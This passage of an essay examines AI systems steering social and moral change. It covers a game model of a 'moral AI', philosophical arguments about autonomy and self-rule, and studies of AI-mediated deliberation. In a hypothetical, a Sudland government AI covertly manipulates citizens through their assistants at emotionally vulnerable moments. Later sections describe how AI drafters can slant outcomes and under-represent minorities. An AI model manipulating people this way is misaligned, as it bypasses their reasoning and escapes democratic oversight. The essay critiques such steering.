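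Suppose 40% of farmers are conditional cooperators and there is no AI. If the chance that a stranger is honest is q, honesty is worth 6q to a conditional cooperator, and cheating is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Honesty is better only if q is more than one half. But at most 40% of strangers could be honest, so conditional cooperators cheat like everyone else, and all farmers earn 1. In the model, the type that earns more becomes more common, so with equal earnings the share of conditional cooperators stays at 40%.

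Now each farmer can choose a "moral AI", which can only be honest, or an unconstrained AI, which leaves the decision to the farmer. Both sides see the other's choice before they trade. Selfish farmers never choose the moral AI, because it would stop them from cheating. For a conditional cooperator, the effect of choosing it depends on the partner:

| Partner | Result with unconstrained AI | Result with moral AI | Difference |
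|---|---|---|---|
| Has the moral AI | Both honest: 6 | Both honest: 6 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | Both cheat: 1 | Both honest: 6 | +5 |
| Selfish | Both cheat: 1 | Partner cheats: 0 | −1 |

The purpose of the technology is to produce the gain in the second row. A conditional cooperator who sees that a stranger has the moral AI no longer has to guess how the stranger will behave, and responds honestly.

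If nobody else has adopted the moral AI, a conditional cooperator expects to gain 0.4 × 5 = 2 and lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so adopting is worthwhile. As others adopt it, adopting changes the behaviour of fewer partners. The gain and loss balance when conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI make up 12% of all farmers, since 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. By then, 70% of conditional cooperators, or 28% of all farmers, have adopted the moral AI.

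Both sides are now honest in about 15% of trades, up from none. In another 34%, a selfish farmer cheats someone with the moral AI, and in the remaining 52% both sides cheat.

Selfish farmers earn 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12. Conditional cooperators with the moral AI earn 3 from any conditional cooperator, whichever AI the other farmer uses, and nothing from selfish farmers, so they earn 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI earn 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.56. The average for all conditional cooperators is 1.31. Both types therefore earn more than the 1 they earned before, but selfish farmers gain much more, so their share of the population grows.

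| Conditional cooperators, as a share of farmers | Share of them using the moral AI | Trades honest on both sides | Their average earnings | Selfish farmers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 14.6% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 7.0% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When only 20% are left, they earn slightly less than they would if the moral AI didn't exist. Some still use it because they value mutual honesty for more than the money. The decline stops at one sixth, where even the first adopter's expected gain (1/6 × 5) only equals the expected loss (5/6 × 1), so nobody has a reason to adopt.

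By then everyone cheats and earns 1, as they did before the moral AI existed, but only one farmer in six is a conditional cooperator, down from two in five. If someone later found a better way for honest people to recognise one another, far fewer of them would be left to use it.

The problem would arise even without the AI. If conditional cooperators made up more than half of farmers, they could be honest with strangers unaided, and selfish farmers would still earn more by cheating them. The moral AI keeps some honesty going when the conditional cooperators' share is much lower, so that share falls further.

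Two imperfections change where the decline in conditional cooperators stops. If farmers could see a partner's AI only half the time, the moral AI would win less trust, and people would give it up when conditional cooperators had fallen to one third. If farmers could always see the AI but it failed to bind its user one time in five, it would become slightly more attractive, because users could sometimes cheat back, and the decline would continue to one seventh. So in this model, a moral AI that is easier to recognise, or that binds its users a little less strictly, leaves fewer conditional cooperators.

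### Refusing to deal with cheats

Farmers in the basic model have to trade with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also let each side walk away after seeing the other's AI. Suppose walking away is worth 0.5, which is better than being cheated but worse than mutual cheating.

In one possible outcome, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't. Selfish farmers use it too, but only because they would otherwise have no partners. Everyone earns 3, so neither type has an advantage and the share of conditional cooperators stays at 40%. This is the best result in the model, although the selfish farmers are no less selfish than before.

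But the old pattern can also survive. At the 40% starting point, one in six farmers with an unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator, who will be honest with a moral-AI user. For a moral-AI user, trading with a farmer who has an unconstrained AI is therefore worth 1/6 × 6 = 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for walking away. A single moral-AI user who started refusing to trade would be worse off, so moral-AI users keep trading and selfish farmers keep cheating them.

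Refusal can make things worse. If conditional cooperators are down to 10%, they may all use the moral AI and refuse to trade with everyone else. They then earn 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75, while selfish farmers, who still trade with one another, earn 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The cooperators' share can therefore keep falling at a level where it would have held steady in the basic model.

The model doesn't predict which pattern a country would end up with, so a planner might have to help. An egg market that admitted only farmers with the moral AI would make refusal the rule, so no farmer would have to start refusing alone. A fine of more than 2 for cheating a moral-AI user would also protect honest farmers, because cheating one would then earn less than dealing honestly. Farmers would still be free to choose whether to use the AI.

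The government could also make the moral AI compulsory. Everyone would earn 3, and selfish farmers would have nobody to exploit. This scheme is closer to the God Machine, but farmers would know about the restriction and could campaign against it. Compulsion wouldn't make them more honest, though. The share of conditional cooperators would stay at 40%, which is too low to sustain honesty without help, so all the farmers would cheat again as soon as the law lapsed.

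### What the model leaves out

Everything after the first round depends on the assumption that people who earn more pass on their preferences more successfully. This is standard in the field and plausible for businesses, where firms that lose money close and others copy the ones that do well. It is less plausible for families, because people in rich countries generally have fewer children than people in poor ones, and children also learn values from teachers, friends and religious communities. In the terms of the Price equation, Ao and Wu assume that earnings determine how many learners each person has and that learners copy their teachers faithfully. If enough children of selfish farmers learned honesty at school, the share of conditional cooperators could rise even while cooperators earned less.

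The model also keeps each person's character fixed. Ao and Wu say explicitly that the mix of people in the population changes and that nobody becomes less moral. If a machine always kept real users honest, they might become worse at judging whom to trust, which would add to the damage. But they might also get used to honest dealing and keep it up without the machine, as some players in the common-fund experiments kept cooperating without enforcement.

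Farmers in the model never meet the same partner twice, and nobody has a reputation. In real trade, a farmer who hid disease would soon struggle to find buyers. Ao and Wu cite research in which cooperative people do well because they mostly deal with one another, and their own results on refusal suggest how much this can matter.

Finally, the model gives the direction of change but not its speed, so the fall from 40% to one sixth could take decades or many centuries. The model isn't based on data, and its payoffs are only illustrative. Researchers could test the first half of the argument soon, in online markets where AI agents trade for people, by checking whether sellers whose agents can't cheat earn less than those whose agents can. To test the second half, they would have to follow those sellers for years and see whether fewer people came to share their values.

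## The value of people shaping their own future

Suppose a steering program avoided all the harms described so far. Its forecasts were good, people kept their moral skills, nothing became permanent, and the hens left their cages. Something could still be missing if it matters who brings about a change as well as what the change is.

Two imaginary countries, Norland and Sudland, both ban cages for hens in 2050. In Norland, a farm worker publishes photographs of caged hens in 2030. Campaigners lose two referendums, farmers block roads with tractors, and families argue before voters narrowly approve the ban. In Sudland, a government AI system concludes in 2030 that cages should go. It has people's AI assistants bring up hens when each user is most receptive, offers farmers loans just as their old cages wear out, and picks the best date for a vote. The ban passes, and hardly anyone quarrels.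 Afterwards, the hens are equally well off in both countries, and the same share of people say that cages are cruel.

Current chatbots couldn't do this, since eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's views on basic income. But if Sudland lacks nothing even with a system that could, then the only thing wrong with steering is its risks.

### Finding moral mistakes

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill defends freedom for its results. He argues that people discover moral errors by disputing openly and by trying different ways of life, which he called experiments in living. A silenced opinion may be wholly or partly right. Even if it is wrong, people who never have to answer it forget why they disagree with it.

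Both methods worked in Norland. Some farmers gave up cages in the 2030s, and their neighbours could see that they stayed in business. Defenders of cages pointed out that hens in crowded barns peck one another, sometimes to death. They were right about that, so Norland's law bans cages and also limits the size of flocks.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar case in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery. She argued that people with power over others are bad at noticing their own moral errors, and that thinking in private seldom corrects those errors. Revolts by enslaved people and mass petitions forced those in power to confront the question of slavery. Emancipation then tested the planters' prediction that freed people would not work.

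But Sudland might do just as well without the quarrels. Its AI system could have read every study of pecking and written the same limit into the law. If the system finds moral errors more reliably than citizens do, Mill's argument is a reason to rely on the system.

A single system can be more likely to miss a moral error than a divided country, even if it is better at noticing errors than any one group of citizens. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of noticing a given error, while each of ten groups has only a 20% chance. If the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That group still has to persuade the others, and the advantage disappears if all ten groups get their opinions from the same assistants.

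Mill's argument therefore counts against steering that is secret or irreversible, or that silences its critics. People can't dispute a plan they don't know about, or correct a mistake in a plan that can't be changed. An open program that banned cages in two regions, published the results and invited criticism would be close to what Mill wanted, though he had in mind people who choose their own experiments.

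Mill also limited this argument. He held that despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed to improve them, because they could not yet learn from free discussion. Mill spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. An AI system far more capable than people could make the same case for ruling everyone, and if it were right about its abilities, anyone relying only on an argument about results would have no reply.

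### Views that people can call their own

A woman in Sudland who thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages may give the same reasons as a woman in Norland. But the system raised the subject with her on the evening her dog died, because it predicted that she would be easily moved then. If its goal had been to make her accept cages, it would have picked a different evening and story, and she would now accept them. So her view depends on the system's goal, and hardly at all on what cages do to hens.

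Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning is manipulation. According to the argument from autonomy, a view someone acquires by manipulation isn't fully their own, even if it is correct.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a momentous choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They convert when someone coerces them into a new way of valuing things, and drift when they enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji worries that AI can keep the outward signs of opting while people in fact convert or drift. Sudland's vote was one such outward sign. The terms describe how people enter a future, not how it turns out, so someone may be happy in a life they drifted into.

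One objection is that nobody chooses their upbringing or culture, so if unchosen influences make a view someone else's, hardly anyone has views of their own. The woman in Norland may care about hens because her grandmother kept some, and she learned to pity animals long before she could assess reasons for it. Parents and schools also steer children on purpose, often by influencing their feelings.

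One reply is that the origin of a view matters less than whether the person can accept the view after learning where it came from. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a test of this sort. The woman in Norland can think about her grandmother's influence and be glad of it. The woman in Sudland might feel used if she read the system's logs. But the system could also have shaped her not to mind, just as it could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who was glad to be one, so the test works only if the steering has left her able to judge it.

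Parents also give children more chance to break free than Sudland's system does. They disagree with the neighbours, lose much of their influence when the child grows up, and aren't very good at predicting which story will work. Schools can publish what they teach. A single system that talks to every family for life, with far more skill than its users have, leaves people much less chance to break free. This is a difference of degree, and a state that controlled every school and newspaper would leave them almost as little chance without any AI.

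Not everyone in Norland reasoned their way to a vote either. Some people voted for the ban because a singer they liked supported it. The argument from autonomy doesn't require that everyone reason well, but it counts against methods that work by preventing them from doing so. It is therefore an argument against covert and manipulative steering, but not against open persuasion. It also gives little reason to oppose a tax on caged eggs, which changes what people buy without tampering with what they think.

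### Making one's own rules

Suppose that Sudland's system had published its plan, given people honest reasons and manipulated nobody, but that it was accountable to no one and no citizen could have stopped it. Many people would still object, for the same reason that they object to a well-run colony. They think a people has a claim to make its own rules even if somebody else would make better ones. In 1960, the United Nations General Assembly declared that a colony's lack of political or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying its independence.

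In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that people value taking part in government partly because it affirms their status as free and equal members of the community. He points out that a patient mostly wants a cancer diagnosis to be correct, and it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But something seems to be lost when a robot judge sentences a criminal, even if the robot is less biased than a human judge, because it isn't a fellow citizen and can't answer for what it does.

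A decision about cages is partly like a diagnosis and partly like a criminal sentence. The diagnostic part is finding out how many hens break bones, which Norland would be foolish to settle by a vote. Deciding how much cheap food is worth a given amount of pain is more like sentencing. Tasioulas also doubts that such questions always have a single best answer. If several answers are reasonable, a people expresses its own character by choosing among them, and it loses that chance when a system chooses for it. Even if a system predicted what Sudlanders would decide, as coherent extrapolated volition would for humanity, they would not have made the decision themselves.

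The hardest objection is that self-rule can do terrible harm, especially to those who have no part in it. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one to keep women out of national elections. They voted to admit women in 1971, but the men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept excluding women from cantonal votes until a federal court overruled them in 1990. Few people now think the court wronged those men. They had a claim to govern themselves, but they were also governing women. Hens are in a worse position than the women were, since they can never vote. A people's claim to make its own rules is therefore weakest where the rules mainly affect others, and Norland can't use it to defend cruelty.

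Mill's more practical argument for self-rule, in an 1859 essay on foreign intervention, was that freedom would not last if outsiders won it for a people who had not cared enough to win it themselves. Japan's postwar constitution is a partial counterexample. American officials drafted most of it in about a week in 1946, and nobody amended it in its first seventy-five years in force. But people can make an imposed rule their own if they are free to get rid of it, and Japan's parliament debated the draft before adopting it and could later have tried to change it.

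A people could also choose to be steered. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. A country can hand a task to an AI system and still rule itself, as it does when it appoints judges or a central bank, provided citizens can inspect the system's work and dismiss it. So by this argument, unaccountable steering is wrong, even if it is open and kind, and so is irreversible steering, because later generations never agreed to it. If Sudland's parliament had debated the plan in public, approved it and kept the power to switch the system off, Sudlanders would have much less reason to object.

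### Winning a reform and being given one

Norland might still have something that this improved Sudland lacks, because Norlanders ended cages themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky explored this idea in his 2008 and 2009 essays on "fun theory", about what would make a life worth living once technology could solve most problems. In *High Challenge*, he imagines developers who make a computer game ever easier until the player just stares at a screen that says "YOU WIN". *Amputation of Destiny* discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in a utopia run by vastly superior machines and seldom do anything that matters much. As a remedy, *Free to Optimize* suggests that an AI could improve the background rules of people's lives and then let them steer within those rules, without picking the best outcome for each person.

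Some theories of moral progress include a similar idea. Buchanan and Powell count a good change as moral progress in the full sense only if people bring it about at least partly by using or improving their moral capacities. By that standard, Norland made moral progress in the full sense, while Sudland mostly just changed for the better.

Tasioulas applies the point to individual lives. He thinks that living well consists mainly in successfully pursuing worthwhile things. If it were only a feeling of contentment, a government could supply it by putting a drug in the water. A later essay, *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, places the exercise of reason, communication and social connection at the core of living well. The philosopher Sasha Mudd makes a similar point in Prospect about knowledge, which she values partly for the effort of learning it. A Norlander who campaigned for ten years,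 lost friends over it and finally won has achieved something that the grateful Sudlanders have not.

The victims of a practice may not care whether people ended it through their own efforts. A hen is no better off because the people who freed her struggled to do it. Suppose Sudland's system could have ended cages in 2035 instead of 2050. In a country with 10 million caged hens, that would prevent 150 million hen-years in cages, and the satisfaction voters would get from freeing the hens themselves could not justify the delay. When the victims are people, some do care who ends the practice. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, urged Black Americans to fight for their own freedom, partly because he thought it would establish their standing as equals. But he also wanted slavery to end as soon as possible, whoever ended it.

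Fewer people can also claim the achievement than the argument suggests. Most Norlanders only voted, and those born in 2060 will inherit the ban just as Sudlanders born that year will. If being given a good law made people's lives worse, each generation's reforms would harm the next. New generations do need something worthwhile to do, but they can have that without anyone preserving an old cruelty for them to end.

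This argument applies more widely than the others, because it counts even against steering that is open, reversible and accountable whenever the AI does work that people could have done. But other considerations can easily outweigh it, and it does not justify leaving people free to go on being cruel. It is also compatible with a great deal of help from AI, since campaigners who use AI to analyse ten thousand photographs of henhouses, for example, have still won the campaign themselves.

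### A machine that drafts the agreement

Norland's way of deciding delayed change for the hens by 20 years. Real consultations can be as slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American patients, doctors and officials redesigned the system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. AI that helped people decide together might save much of that time and still leave the decision to them.

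The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement. The machine works with small groups, usually of five. Each member first spends five minutes writing a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many group statements. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The machine counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group one or more of the top drafts.

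The members then rank the statements themselves, write private criticisms of the winning statement, and rank a set of revised statements. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

The election tends to reward compromise. Suppose five people are discussing cages, and the first model has drafted three statements:

| | Two members | Two members | One member |
|---|---|---|---|
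| First choice | Ban cages now | Keep cages | Ban cages in ten years |
| Second choice | Ban cages in ten years | Ban cages in ten years | Ban cages now |
| Third choice | Keep cages | Ban cages now | Keep cages |

Only one member likes the ten-year ban best, but it beats every other option head-to-head by three votes to two. It therefore wins under the Schulze method, which the designers give as an example of a suitable counting rule.

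### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member chosen at random to mediate. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, though people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

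In later groups without a human mediator, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases. People's views also moved closer together. In the first set of groups, the share unanimously on one side of a question rose from 23% to 39%. Views didn't converge in 75 comparison groups, where people rated one another's opinions without any group statement.

Those people didn't talk to one another either, so the experiment can't show that the machine works better than a conversation. The group converged about as much when the human mediator's statement won, which is some evidence that mediation in general produces the effect.

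The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. On five of them, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
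| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Every group used the machine, so nobody knows how far opinions would have shifted in three hours of ordinary discussion.

On asylum, a minority view became the majority view, so it matters whether the machine pushed people towards it. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards a position moved further towards it. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant, so a modest push remains possible. Comparing groups could also miss a slant common to all of them.

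In a later experiment, people used AI before a discussion and then talked among themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

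The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups on a standard index of how well people give reasons and respect counterarguments in discussion. Writing alone made no detectable difference. Over the whole session, people changed their minds by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the chatbot didn't steer them. The improvement in discussion is less certain, because the same language model coached the participants and scored the discussions. It may have given higher scores to a style it had taught them, although the researchers compared its scores for a sample of 108 messages with human judgements.

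The results from the video groups also help in interpreting the Habermas Machine, because they show that ordinary conversation can bring people together too, at least when they have read the same short briefing first. Members of these groups simply talked, and the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group still narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the chatbot groups.

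### Whether the drafter steers

Whoever drafts the options has power over the result, even though the Habermas Machine has no view about cages and one session is too short to count as steering a society. In the example of the five members, if the first model had not proposed a ban starting in ten years, an immediate ban would have beaten keeping cages by three votes to two. Every member still ranks the statements freely, but including that compromise keeps hens in cages for another decade.

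Drafting can also affect what people think they believe. In two thirds of rounds, participants in the original experiment said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written. The machine may have put their thoughts into better words, or they may have adopted views from its draft. Probably both happened, but we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed.

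Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* that a high level of agreement is a poor guide to whose ideas people have agreed on. They had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in changing pairs. Agreement was about equally strong when agents made up an eighth of the group and when they made up three quarters. But groups with few agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many settled on "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents took part as group members, not as mediators. People also have no strong feelings about such a shape, so the agents' influence could be smaller when people discuss something they care about.

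A mediator could also leave out minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions and found that they systematically under-represented minorities. These models wrote summaries without the simulated election that the Habermas Machine uses. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight in the group statements was 29% at first and 36% after members had written criticisms.

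That result comes from groups of about five, so a single dissenter is a fifth of the group. To include 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in two further rounds. People could check each step, which is an advantage. But a view held by one person in a hundred would be missing from about 90% of the tables (0.99¹⁰ is 0.90), and at most of the others only one person would hold it. The campaign against cages in Norland might have had about that share of support in 2030.

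In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues more broadly that the machine is designed as if agreement were the purpose of deliberation, whereas Habermas thought that people should be open to agreement but might never reach it. Participants write and vote alone, so they never have to answer one another. In the experiments, a language model also proposed the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

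The last complaint is the easiest to fix, and Palomo Hernández grants that people could use the machine on questions of their own. Changing the machine's instructions could partly address the complaint about agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a prompt could tell the machine to highlight disagreement, and the machine's designers say that a statement could record what the group disputes as well as what it accepts. They also describe the statements as proposals that people can reject. It is harder to fix the fact that participants don't argue with each other, because the machine works by mediating privately. This spares shy people from social pressure, but it also means that a farmer never has to explain the photographs to a campaigner in person.

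Seeking agreement could also have slowed Norland down. In 2031, the statement with the broadest support would probably have been for slightly larger cages, and campaigners who refused that compromise looked unreasonable for years. Putting every moral question to such a machine for fifty years would steadily push a country towards whatever most participants could already accept, and the participants would never include hens. A government that chose the machine to produce that effect would be steering social change.

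Researchers could measure the drafter's power by giving the same opinions to two mediators, instructing one to lean slightly towards banning cages and the other towards keeping them, and randomly assigning groups to each. If both sets of groups endorsed their statements equally strongly but ended up with different views, people would need protection from the drafter. They could write some of the drafts themselves, use mediators from rival developers, and publish the options that lost. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment with about 400 students that separates using AI to learn about a topic from using it to combine people's views, which should help show where the influence comes from.

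*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes another check, which tests whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views as earlier deliberative polls did. In such polls, a representative group gets balanced information and discusses it before answering. The comparison could expose a chatbot that pushes its own views. But Sudland's system could pass even if it secretly moved everyone to the views they would have reached in a fair discussion. A check on results can't detect what the arguments from autonomy and self-rule object to.

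In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) take the stricter view that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of the process are valuable in themselves, and that settling conflicts between people with unequal power requires fair, transparent procedures. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. By that standard, Norland's campaigners could use a Habermas Machine to settle their own differences, but parliament shouldn't let one write the cage ban. This may be too strict if members of parliament can see and amend every draft, since human officials already draft most laws. But it is a sensible rule until someone measures how much the drafter influences the result.

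The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and return for further rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) treats limited human attention as the remaining bottleneck and gives people AI representatives that deliberate in their place. In Norland, such representatives might have worked through twenty years of argument about cages in an afternoon and got the hens out sooner. But unless Norlanders then read the arguments and could reject the outcome, they would have had little more to do with ending cages than the people of Sudland.
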